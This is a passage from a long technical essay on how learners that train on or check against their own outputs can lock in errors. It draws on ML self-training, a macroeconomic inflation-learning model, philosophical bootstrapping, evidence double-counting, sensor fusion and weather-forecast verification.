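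A fixed reference limits improvement in the same way. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time, and a reliable test rewards right answers. With β = 1, training raises this share to 40 percent and no further. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a related problem. The penalty kept training stable and the model's outputs varied, but over time could come to dominate the training objective, making updates progressively smaller. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model.

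*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) proves for an idealised model that refreshing the reference removes the limit. The proof treats each complete response as a single choice and assumes exact updates and enough model capacity. If the reward is correct and the initial model has some chance of answering correctly, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 with repeated refreshes. In the example, it rises from 20 percent to 40, 65, 83 and 93 percent.

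But the arithmetic is the same when the reward is wrong. If the reward comes from the model's own majority vote and the majority is mistaken, each refresh of the reference brings the model closer to always making that mistake. Refreshing helps only if something outside the model determines what counts as correct.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a source. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems, rewarding it for certainty in four ways, and compared it with a model rewarded for passing test cases. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the best certainty reward reached 16.6 percent at step 30, while training on test cases reached 15.4 percent at step 100. But scores under the certainty rewards then levelled off or fell, in the worst case to 9.3 percent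 by step 200. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

Those runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. When Jin and colleagues added one with strength β = 0.005, it delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. This may be because, in the idealised formula, a penalty that weak could let the odds grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰ before stopping them. That figure is only a rough guide, because training methods scale rewards and penalties differently.

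*Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for agreeing with the largest cluster of its own answers fell from 71.8 percent to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, between training steps 120 and 140. Adding a reward for certainty delayed the collapse to about step 240. Training remained stable when both rewards were combined with KL-Cov, a penalty that restrains changes to selected tokens. This shows that the model kept its abilities, but not that it corrected its initial mistakes.

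A delay helps if outside data arrive before the damage is done. Jin and colleagues switched some models from certainty rewards to test cases and trained them for 40 more steps. With one of the rewards, self-certainty, a model that switched after 50 steps reached 15.1 percent, about the same as a model trained on test cases throughout, while one that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0 percent. But with two of the other rewards, switching late lowered the score by less than half a percentage point, so the damage didn't always last.

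### Averaged teachers

Another common form of caution uses two copies of a model. The teacher produces the labels or targets, and the student trains on them. After each update, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

next teacher = c × current teacher + (1 − c) × student,

where c is often 0.999. This exponential moving average smooths out sudden changes in the student. Researchers in image recognition have used it since at least 2017, partly to stop a network from learning its own mistakes.

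In the coin example, an averaged teacher is equivalent to damping. Suppose the student trains on 10 percent real tosses and 90 percent tosses simulated by the teacher. Each round then multiplies the teacher's error by 1 − 0.1 × (1 − c), which is the damped multiplier with η = 1 − c, so the error shrinks slowly toward zero. A frozen teacher, with c = 1, acts as an anchor. The student moves from 0.7 to 0.68 in the first round and stays there, because nine-tenths of its data always come from the original belief.

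An averaged teacher should therefore do better in the long run when training corrects errors, and a frozen one when training compounds them. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a case with no true labels at all. They took a network trained on clean photographs and let it adapt to corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images, using targets from its teacher. In one method the student learned to match the teacher's predictions ("consistency"), and in the other it learned to give two altered versions of an image similar internal features ("contrastive"). Without adaptation, the network classified 17 to 18 percent of the images correctly. The student's accuracy with each teacher was:

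| Method and test | Averaged teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, one pass through the images | 27.3% | 28.8% |
| Consistency, 20 passes | 7.9% | 31.3% |
| Consistency, long test with changing corruptions | 1.6% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, one pass | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| Contrastive, 20 passes | 22.1% | 36.9% |
| Contrastive, long test with changing corruptions | 5.8% | 31.8% |

After one pass, the choice of teacher made little difference, which may be why earlier studies with shorter tests missed the problem. Sójka and colleagues attribute the later decline to the shrinking share of the starting weights in the teacher's average. After n updates, that share is cⁿ. With c = 0.999, it halves about every 690 updates, while the student's accumulated errors take its place. With c = 0.9999, it halves about every 6,900. In another method they tested, a teacher updated this slowly beat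 the frozen one over 20 passes but did much worse over 100.

The frozen teacher prevented the collapse without making the network accurate. Even in its best result, the student misclassified 63 percent of the images.

Results for language models are mixed. In self-distillation, a language model learns from a teacher that is another version of itself, often with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher was stable but limited the student's improvement, because the teacher didn't reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge, and an averaged teacher worked best. *LoopRPT* (2026), which trains models that process each input several times, also reports that a frozen teacher prevented a collapse but kept the student's abilities close to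 those of its starting version, while an averaged teacher allowed further improvement.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that a cautiously updated teacher, which moved 5 percent of the way to the student at each update, led to worse results than a frozen one. Training made the student more confident, so the updated teacher gave more confident answers, which made the student more confident again. Responses became shorter and performance fell.

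In a run of 300 steps on chemistry questions, *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) compared several schedules:

| Teacher | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaced by the student every 50 steps | Collapsed at step 189 |
| Averaged | 0.713 |
| Frozen at the start | 0.725 |
| Frozen from step 100 | 0.765 |
| Replaced only when the student passed certain checks | 0.806 |

The copy of the student from step 100 was a better anchor than the starting version, presumably because the student had improved by then. However, if the teacher is replaced at fixed intervals, the new teacher can be a copy of a student that has just become worse.

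Updating the teacher more often can raise a model's score or lower it. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) trained a network to find objects in new kinds of images without labels. The network scored 46.2 percent when the teacher was frozen, 47.4 percent when it was updated once per pass through the data, and 45.8 percent when it was updated twice per pass. These gaps are small, and the experiments in this section differ in their tasks, lengths and sources of outside information, so they don't establish a single best schedule.

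A teacher can also keep a fixed share of the starting model. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) derives a teacher that averages the logarithms of the probabilities given by a reference model and the current model. If the two models have equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 to heads, the teacher assigns it 0.82. The paper offers a moving-average teacher as a substitute that needs fewer resources, but the two teachers can behave differently over a long run because the starting model's weight in a moving average fades to zero, while a reference that stays fixed keeps the same weight in the first teacher.

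### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold restricts which labels enter the training data. FixMatch, an influential image-recognition method from 2020, trains on the network's own label for an image only if the network gives that label a high probability, typically at least 95 percent. If the network gives a picture of a deer a 60 percent chance of being a dog, FixMatch leaves the picture out, which neither strengthens nor corrects the mistake. If the network gives "dog" a 97 percent chance, FixMatch trains on the wrong label.

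Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued in *CLS* that models trained with this approach still learn from their own wrong labels. They trained two networks that exchanged confident labels, and gave less weight to uncertain labels instead of discarding them all.

Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a strict threshold could cause the problem it was meant to prevent. At the start of training, the network had low confidence in nearly all its predictions, so almost all its labels fell below the threshold. The network then overfitted the few images with true labels, and the resulting errors affected the labels that later passed the threshold.

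Zhu and colleagues instead estimated, after each pass through the data, how likely a label was to be right given the current spread of confidence scores. On CIFAR-10 with only 40 labelled images, this reduced the error from 13.8 to 7.5 percent. With 4,000 labelled images, the error was nearly the same with or without the method (4.3 and 4.2 percent).

A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness later in training, when the network is confident about too many answers. Jin and colleagues found that rewarding certainty raised it for both right and wrong programs, so it became a poorer guide to which programs were right. They didn't test a threshold, but an example shows how this would affect one. Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers are right, and at first 60 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones pass the threshold. About 3 percent of the accepted answers are then wrong.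 If confidence rises until 95 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones pass, about 27 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the model's accuracy and the threshold haven't changed.

### A government that learns a false trade-off

The weight that a learner gives to old data can determine whether it stays with a false belief. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, show this with a government that wants to keep both inflation and unemployment low. In their model, which builds on earlier work by the economist Thomas Sargent, the government chooses an inflation target, and actual inflation differs from the target by a small random amount. In percent, with the numbers used in their simulations,

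unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + random shock.

The public knows the inflation target and expects it. Only surprise inflation reduces unemployment, so average unemployment is 5 percent whatever the target, and the best target is zero.

The government doesn't know this. It fits a straight line that predicts unemployment from inflation alone, then chooses the inflation target that minimises the sum of the squares of inflation and predicted unemployment. Suppose it first believes that unemployment is 8 minus inflation. It chooses a target of 4, and because the public expects 4, the new data follow the line 9 minus inflation. The next target is 4.5, and the next line is 9.5 minus inflation. As this repeats, the line approaches 10 minus inflation and the target approaches 5.

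At that point, the government expects 5 percent unemployment and gets it. It believes zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10 percent, but unemployment would stay at 5. The line correctly describes the effect of surprises, which cause all the variation in inflation in the data because the target never changes. Cho and colleagues call this an experimentation trap. The government could discover its mistake only by trying a range of inflation targets, but it has no reason to do so unless it already doubts the trade-off.

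Damped updates, which move a model only part of the way to each refit, don't help it correct itself. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online economics lecture with code, uses them to compute the self-confirming error. In a version where the fitted line also includes past inflation and unemployment, moving halfway to each refit led to the same false belief from all ten random starting points.

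The way the government fits its line does change the inflation rate it settles on. If it predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment, it overestimates how much a point of inflation lowers unemployment. QuantEcon calculates that, with random shocks of equal size, the government then settles on 10 percent inflation instead of 5, again with unemployment at 5 percent.

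### Why discounting old data leads to escapes

If the government weights all past data equally, each new observation matters less than the last, and its belief settles at the false trade-off. If it instead gives each new observation a constant weight, called the gain, the weight of older ones fades. With a gain of 0.02, an observation's weight halves about every 34 periods. Economists use such rules when they suspect that the economy is changing. Here the economy doesn't change, but under this rule a run of unusual shocks can still move the estimates.

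An escape begins when, by chance, inflation and unemployment are both higher than usual in some periods and both lower in others. This hides the trade-off in the recent data and flattens the fitted line. The government then thinks inflation reduces unemployment less than it used to think, so it lowers its inflation target, say from 5 to 4. The public expects the lower target, and unemployment stays around 5.

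Inflation had previously rarely strayed more than about half a point from 5, so the new observations near 4 lie far from the rest of the data and have a large effect on the line's slope. They show lower inflation with no rise in unemployment, so the line becomes flatter still. The government then cuts its target again, and the next observations lie even further away. The process stops when the line is almost flat and the target is close to zero.

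As the high-inflation data fade, most of the remaining data come from a period when the target barely moved. Surprise inflation did reduce unemployment in that period, so the government again concludes that it can trade higher inflation for lower unemployment, and it gradually raises its target. Discounting older data made the escape from high inflation possible, but it also erases the evidence that zero inflation doesn't raise unemployment.

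QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* simulates the simpler version of this model, without past values in the line. Over 20,000 periods with a gain of 0.02, the target averaged 2.47 percent. The target was above 4 percent in only 10 percent of periods and below 2 percent in 34 percent. The false trade-off was still the only fixed point, but the government spent little time near it.

QuantEcon also ran 400 simulations for each of several gains, starting at the false belief, and recorded how long the first escape took:

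| Gain | Average periods until first escape |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 28 |
| 0.02 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 174 |
| 0.005 | 406 |

All these escapes led to low inflation. The smaller the gain, the longer the government kept its mistaken policy, so in this model more cautious updating prolongs the error.

Cho and colleagues prove that the expected time to escape grows exponentially as the gain approaches zero. The simulations show little of this exponential growth at the gains in the table, where the waiting time is roughly 1.4 to 2 divided by the gain. QuantEcon calculates that the exponential factor lengthens the wait by only about 2 percent at a gain of 0.02, and does not multiply it by 12 until the gain falls to 0.0002.

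Cho and colleagues also found that escapes happen sooner when the government's line includes past inflation and unemployment. Their theoretical rate for that version relied on a shortcut that Williams later corrected, but escapes also came sooner in their simulations, which didn't depend on the shortcut.

The low-inflation belief is also false, because it implies that even surprise inflation has no effect on unemployment. The government's model leaves out expected inflation, so no line it fits can correctly predict the effects of both surprise inflation and a change in the inflation target. The escape improves policy only because this particular mistake leads the government to choose a target near zero.

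In other models, beliefs don't necessarily escape in a useful direction. *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models* (Williams, 2018) studies a monopolist who estimates demand, giving less weight to older data. If shocks to costs and demand are correlated, the monopolist's beliefs repeatedly escape from the only self-confirming equilibrium, and the price rises sharply before gradually falling back. These large price swings don't occur if the shocks are independent.

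## Is agreement with one's own outputs evidence of being right?

The government in the inflation model gets the unemployment it predicts, and the coin forecaster's simulated tosses match its forecast. Since 2000, philosophers have argued about a simpler case of this kind, in which someone checks an instrument against beliefs that came from that instrument.

Jonathan Vogel introduced the case that year in a paper called *Reliabilism Leveled*, and Barnett (2013) retells it in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it works. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember filling it. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She combines this belief with the reading and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After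 ten days she credits the gauge with ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that it is reliable.

Each step resembles everyday reasoning. Roxanne can see what the dial reads, and most drivers believe their fuel gauges without testing them. If the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, the reading is correct. Ten successes out of ten are normally good evidence too, since a gauge that gave one of five readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million. But Roxanne never compared the gauge with the tank, so she would have credited it with the same perfect record even if its readings had been random.

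Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. According to reliabilism, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified because the gauge works, and the other steps seem to follow. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends to any theory that lets you gain knowledge from a source before you know the source is reliable. Such a theory seems to make knowledge of the source's reliability far too easy to get, which Cohen called the problem of easy knowledge.

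An obvious remedy is to require that we know a source is reliable before we trust it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this requirement threatens to lead to scepticism, unless we can know without evidence that some sources are reliable. If Roxanne checked the gauge with a dipstick, for example, she would be relying on the dipstick, her eyesight and her memory, and each of these would need its own check. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that we have to accept either scepticism or some bootstrapping.

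### Which step to reject

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule in 2010, called No Feedback, for conclusions drawn in stages. Suppose you infer intermediate conclusions from your premises and then use them to argue for a further claim. Under the rule, the argument fails if the premises alone don't make that claim probable enough. Roxanne's premises are the ten readings, and her intermediate conclusions are the ten fuel levels. The readings alone don't make it likely that the gauge is reliable, so the rule blocks her from concluding that it is.

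The rule blocks this inference even though the gauge is reliable and all her beliefs about the fuel are true. She may keep believing them, but she can't use them as evidence that the gauge is reliable. Dipstick measurements would be new premises, and if they matched the gauge's readings, the match would be evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on her earlier conclusions.

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that Weisberg rejects too much of this type of reasoning, and that modest restrictions on it are enough to rule out Roxanne's. Using a theory in its own test can be sound. For example, a chemist might use a gas law to calculate the law's constant from one measurement, then use the law and that constant to predict a second measurement. The chemist relies on the law throughout, but the second measurement could still contradict it.

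Roxanne's procedure could not have produced evidence against the gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), calls such a procedure a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. The investigator starts with no justification for the claim. She knows that by some particular later time she will have no justification for denying it. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will have justification for it by then.

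Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it isn't. The rumour is true, and so is every story. But the stories don't help the king learn whether the rumour is true, because he already knew he would hear such stories either way.

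An investigation can be certain to succeed without being no-lose. If you drill where there is oil just below the surface, you will find it, but as far as you knew when you started, the hole might have been dry. Vogel's harder objection is that the process by which people know they are conscious can never return the answer "no", yet nobody thinks this makes it unreliable. Titelbaum replies that this case fails his first condition, which requires that the investigator start without justification for the belief. Anyone able to investigate whether they are conscious already has justification for believing that they are.

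One way to rule out no-lose investigations is to assume that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. Suppose Roxanne finished her ten days and noticed that she still had no justification for trusting the gauge. Since she knew a reliable gauge would have given her some, she could infer that the gauge was unreliable. But she also knew the investigation couldn't count against the gauge. So it would have to end with her having justification for trusting the gauge, and she could have worked this out on the first day. Titelbaum argues that if you have justification for believing that you will later have justification for a claim, you already have justification for the claim (barring special cases such as memory loss). Roxanne would then have had justification for trusting the gauge from the start, which contradicts the first condition.

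Some philosophers accept circular support for a source's reliability. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, was mostly optimistic about justifying reliability claims despite the circularity, and Barnett lists Van Cleve among the few who would allow Roxanne's conclusion. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, argues that recent attempts of this kind fail.

If they are right, Roxanne ends up with a justified belief, because her gauge is reliable. But a second driver whose gauge gives random readings could reason exactly as she does. A reliabilist can say that only Roxanne is justified, but neither driver can tell from her own record whether her gauge is reliable. So even if Roxanne's conclusion is justified in the reliabilist's sense, her perfect record doesn't help anyone find out whether a gauge works.

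Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake comes earlier, when she first believes the gauge. He argues that if she were entitled to believe it had made no errors in ten days, it would be very hard to explain why she shouldn't conclude that it is reliable. He therefore holds that we need a reason to think an outside source is reliable before we trust it. He suggests that our own faculties, such as reasoning, are different. If we may use them without first establishing that they are reliable, there may be nothing wrong with using them to check themselves.

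### How far to trust an untested source

Barnett also gives a version of his answer in terms of probability. Suppose Roxanne's car has a light that shows whether the fuel is low. She thinks it equally likely that the light is always right or that it comes on at random, and that the fuel is low or not. The probability that the light's next signal is correct is then

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Barnett calls this the light's expected reliability, and says that it is how confident she should be in what the light shows.

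If Roxanne treats ten signals as certainly correct, she has a record that a perfect light would always achieve and a random one would achieve one time in 1,024, so her odds that the light is perfect rise from even to 1,024 to 1. If she instead gives each signal a ¾ probability of being correct, her odds stay even, because a perfect light and a random one are equally likely to produce any given sequence of signals. She expects that the light was right either ten times or about five times, and considers the two equally likely.

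The same mistake is possible with a source you already know is reliable. Barnett adapts an example from Weisberg in which Charles knows that his barometer is either 95 or 100 percent reliable and considers both equally likely. He should be 97.5 percent confident in each reading. If he rounds this up to certainty every day for 100 days, he will count 100 correct readings, and his odds that the barometer is perfect will rise from even to about 169 to 1. Each day adds only a little to his confidence in the barometer, but none of the increase comes from checking its readings against the weather. A requirement to trust only reliable sources wouldn't prevent this mistake.

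Asking a source whether it is reliable can provide some evidence that it is. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who answers at random, and says yes when asked if he is truthful. A truthful person would always say yes, and a random answerer would say yes half the time, so the answer raises the odds that the stranger is truthful from even to 2 to 1. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, the question could have produced an unfavourable answer.

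This evidence depends on nobody being a consistent liar. Suppose the stranger is equally likely to be right always, half the time or never. A stranger who is never right would also claim to be truthful. After the claim, the three possibilities have probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent, so the stranger's expected reliability is still one-half. The claim is evidence that the stranger isn't guessing, but not that the stranger isn't consistently wrong.

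### Counting one observation four times

Bayes' rule shows exactly what goes wrong when a belief counts as evidence for itself. The rule can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that a claim starts at even odds and you make an observation that is three times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent.

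Now suppose a program calculates this figure from the starting odds and the observation, and prints "75 percent". Given those inputs, which you already know, it would print this whether or not the claim is true. The printout's likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

If you mistake the printout for another observation of the same strength, the odds become 9 to 1. Making the same mistake twice more raises them to 27 to 1 and then 81 to 1. You have then used one observation four times, and your confidence has risen from 75 to almost 99 percent. Over many such cases, you would be wrong a quarter of the time but expect to be wrong about once in 82.

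Randomness in a model's outputs doesn't make agreement with them evidence of being right. The coin forecaster's simulated tosses would have the same probabilities whether the real coin was fair or biased. A majority vote among a model's own samples can show which answer the model is most likely to give, but if you already knew the model's probabilities, the vote would add no evidence about which answer is right.

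An output can still inform someone who doesn't know what went into it. A colleague who hasn't seen your observation can learn from your estimate of 75 percent, and if they had no other evidence, 3 to 1 would be the right odds. Repeating a calculation can also help, because it may expose an arithmetic error. This benefit doesn't appear in Bayes' rule, which applies to ideal reasoners who have already worked out all the consequences of what they know.

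Agreement can mislead you when your own estimate comes back to you from someone else, as in the lock-in model. Often the overlap is only partial. Suppose two analysts each have two 3-to-1 observations, one of which they share. Each reports odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these gives 81 to 1, but there are only three different observations, so the right answer is 27 to 1. You can correct for the overlap by dividing by 3, but only if you know what evidence the analysts share.

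### Combining estimates with unknown overlap

Engineers face this problem when robots or sensors exchange estimates. A robot may receive a position estimate that is partly based on one it sent earlier. In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a safe way to combine such estimates.

Suppose that two estimates of the same number, a and b, have variances A and B, where the variance is the average squared error. If their errors are independent, the best combination has a variance P given by

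1/P = 1/A + 1/B.

Covariance intersection instead uses weights that add up to 1:

1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B,

and the combined estimate is

P × [ωa/A + (1 − ω)b/B],

where ω is between 0 and 1. If a robot receives its own estimate back, with a variance of 4, the first formula lowers the variance to 2. The second leaves it at 4, for any ω. Julier and Uhlmann proved that if neither original estimate understates its error, the combined one doesn't either, however closely the errors are related.

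For estimates of a single number, covariance intersection gives the smallest variance when all the weight is on the better estimate. The method is more useful when each estimate is more accurate in a different dimension. Suppose one sensor locates a robot with a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another sensor has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction, for a total of 3.2, compared with 5 for either sensor alone.

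In this example, the formula for independent errors gives the same position but a variance of 0.8. The real variance could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.44, depending on how the two sensors' errors are related. The 0.8 figure may therefore be far too low, whereas the 1.6 from covariance intersection is never too low. If the errors really are independent, however, covariance intersection overstates the variance by a factor of two.

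A similar rule works for odds. If four people start from even odds and each report 3 to 1, you can raise each figure to the power of ¼ and multiply the results. This gives 3 to 1, which is right if they all relied on the same observation and too cautious if each made a separate one.

Suppose the people and the AI system in the lock-in model gave each other's estimates weights that add up to 1, and counted only their own new measurements in full. Then passing estimates back and forth couldn't make any of them more confident than the most confident of them already was.

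Covariance intersection prevents overconfidence from counting the same information more than once, but it doesn't correct an error that both estimates share. If both sensors use a map that puts a landmark ten metres too far east, both position estimates may be about ten metres off, and the combined estimate would be too. The method's guarantee doesn't apply because the original variances left out the map error, which can't be detected from the two estimates alone.

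### When a model's own actions look like evidence

When a language model or a similar system acts, its actions become part of the sequence it uses to predict what comes next. In *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 report from the AI company DeepMind, Pedro Ortega and colleagues explain how this can lead a model to draw false conclusions from its own behaviour, an error they call self-delusion.

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and a model learns from recordings of experts who know which. The experts are careless and pick up the right box only three times out of four, so an expert picking up box A is 3-to-1 evidence that the prize is in A. After training, the model has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, and it happens to pick A. If it still treats the choice as an expert's, its odds for A rise to 3 to 1. That makes it more likely to pick A again, and after four choices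 of A its odds are 81 to 1.

If the model picks each box as often as it expects an expert to, and gets no other clues, it will eventually become practically certain about one of the boxes, and half the time that box will be the wrong one. Chance determines the final belief, as it does for the forecaster who simulates ten tosses a round.

Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention is an action that sets something from outside, so it carries no information about whatever would normally have caused it. An expert's choice depends on where the prize is, but the model's choice doesn't. After watching an expert make a choice and seeing the result, the model should use

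P(prize in A) × P(choice | prize in A) × P(result | prize in A, choice),

compare this with the same product for box B, and scale the two so that they add up to 1. When the model makes the choice itself, it should leave out the middle factor.

Suppose the model picks up box A and finds that it feels light, which is three times as likely if the prize is in B. If the model counts its own choice as evidence for A, the two pieces of evidence cancel and it remains undecided. If it ignores its choice, it correctly concludes that the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of B. A model that ignores its own choices can still learn from their results.

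The same problem may affect a language model that writes a wrong date early in an answer. In its training text, an author who gave a date often had some reason for it, so the date was evidence about what had happened. The model's own guess isn't evidence of what happened, but the model may still write the rest of the answer to be consistent with it.

Ortega and colleagues show that a model can be taught not to treat its own actions as evidence. A model trained only on recordings learns to treat every action as evidence, because every action in the recordings was an expert's. To correct this, the developer has the model act while an expert says what they would have done at each step, and trains the model to predict the expert's answers. The model's own uninformed choices don't help it predict those answers, so it learns to disregard them. This training requires an expert who knows where the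 prize is.

Leaving a model's own choices out of the data it is refit on keeps it from becoming certain without evidence. But if the model never receives any information about the boxes, its odds stay even. Similarly, the seller who always charges price A never learns what price B would earn.

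## What must a held-out check be held out from?

Developers usually test a model on data they kept out of its training, because a model can fit accidental features of its training data. But a held-out check can expose an error only if the held-out data could contradict the model's predictions. Suppose the coin forecaster, who believes the probability of heads is 0.7, simulates 10,000 tosses, fits the next estimate to 8,000 of them and keeps 2,000 for testing. The test tosses were simulated from the same belief as the other 8,000, so about 70 percent of them are heads too.

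A common score for such forecasts is log loss, which is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If a share q of the tosses are heads, a belief of p has an average loss of

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, this gives:

| Belief | Loss on simulated tosses | Loss on real tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (false) | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

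Suppose the forecaster has an acceptance gate, a rule that replaces the current model only if a new one passes a test. Somebody then proposes the correct value of 0.5. If the gate uses simulated tosses, it rejects the correction, and more tosses make the rejection more certain. The same is true of any model that gives probabilities, because on the model's own samples, an alternative's average loss exceeds the model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is never negative.

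A gate that uses real tosses needs relatively few to accept the correction. Each real toss adds an average of 0.780 − 0.693 = 0.087 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.5. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so starting from even odds, about 34 real tosses give expected odds of 20 to 1 for the truth (averaging on the logarithmic scale). However, 34 tosses contain 21 or more heads about 11 percent of the time, and the false belief then has the lower loss. With 100 tosses, this happens less than 2 percent of the time. But if the forecaster tests on simulated tosses, about 36 of them give expected odds of 20 to 1 against the truth.

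### Weather forecasts scored against their own analysis

Meteorologists have long known about a similar problem. A weather model needs a starting state for the whole atmosphere, including places without measurements. Forecasting centres therefore combine the latest observations with a short-range forecast from the model to produce an "analysis", which is the starting state for the next forecast. Because the analysis has no gaps, it is also a convenient standard for judging earlier forecasts, but it can contain the model's own errors.

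If a forecast is wrong by f and the analysis by a, comparing them shows only the difference, f − a. The average squared difference is

average of f² + average of a² − 2 × average of fa.

Suppose that forecasts are typically wrong by 2 degrees and analyses by 1, so the average squared error of the forecasts is 4. If the two errors are uncorrelated, checking the forecasts against the analyses gives 5, which is slightly too harsh. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, it gives 2, half the true figure. An error that is always the same in both does not show up in the score. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) gives this reason for expecting overly favourable scores when a model's rainfall forecasts are checked against its own analysis.

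In *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* (2015), Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo describe it as long known that scoring forecasts against the model's own analysis underestimates their errors. NASA researchers measured this underestimate in a simulated atmosphere whose true state they knew. *Spectral Analysis of Forecast Error Investigated with an Observing System Simulation Experiment* reports that it was significant for up to 48 hours.

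The distortion isn't always serious. *Skill of Long-Range Forecasts of Ocean Wave Spectra* (2025) compared a US Navy system's wave forecasts with the system's own analyses and with satellite measurements. The two comparisons largely agreed, although correlations were consistently higher against the analyses. The paper's detailed comparisons were for forecasts 3 and 17 days ahead, when most of the forecast error may no longer have been shared with the analysis.

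The choice of reference can affect scores even when every system is scored against the same one. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to produce analyses directly from observations, and gave them to other AI models as starting points. They scored the resulting forecasts against ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. Forecasts of humidity a few kilometres up reached a given level of error about 18 hours sooner when they started from HealDA than when they started from ERA5. When they scored the same forecasts against HealDA's analysis, every system appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours. They note that a real gain of 24 hours is equivalent to about a decade of traditional model development.

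The apparent gain appeared because HealDA's humidity fields were smoother than ERA5's, which left less detail for a forecast to get wrong. In the extreme case, a forecast and a reference that both showed only the long-term average would match perfectly but be useless. Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing all systems against one fixed reference that doesn't come from machine learning.

ERA5 has limits too, because it also relies on a weather model, and many AI forecasting systems train on it. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) therefore argues for also testing these systems against measurements from weather stations. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020) say in slides that observation errors can reasonably be assumed independent of forecast errors, but that observations cover the globe sparsely. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*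 (2023) adds that station measurements are imperfect and their records can be discontinuous. Such data can still expose a model's errors, because an outside check can be imperfect as long as its errors are unrelated to the model's.

### Learners that test their own models

The government that believed in a false trade-off between inflation and unemployment kept refitting its line but never asked whether a different kind of model would be better. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, gave it a second model, in which inflation has no effect on unemployment and the best inflation target is therefore zero. They compared four strategies, using the same random shocks for each:

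| What the government does | Result |
|---|---|
| Refits the line | Inflation repeatedly falls and then climbs back towards 5 percent |
| Also tests whether the line is flat, and aims for zero inflation if it might be | Almost the same, with a short delay |
| Averages the two models' targets, weighted by their probabilities | It becomes convinced of the false trade-off |
| Uses one model until a test rejects it | It switches to the second model, and inflation stays near zero |

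Testing for a flat line didn't help, because surprise inflation does reduce unemployment and the test detected this. Averaging failed because the second model is also wrong, as it leaves out surprise inflation. Bayes' rule then favoured the model that fitted the data better, although that model led to a worse policy.

The successful strategy used a specification test, which checks whether a model's errors show a pattern the model should have explained. While the government held the false belief, its model passed the test. The model failed only when an unusual run of shocks caused an escape from high inflation. The second model could fail too, but this was so much less likely that in practice the government never went back to the first.

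Cho and Kasa prove that as refitting becomes more gradual, the learner comes to use, almost all the time, the model least likely to produce data that lead to its own rejection. This model needn't be the true one or the one with the best results. In their second example, the government is unsure whether to estimate the trade-off using a classical or a Keynesian assumption, and testing leads it to the wrong model.

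A learner may keep a false model even when the true one is available for comparison. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), a learner uses one model at a time and switches only if a rival fits clearly better. The learner compares their fit using the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the rival divided by the probability under the current model.

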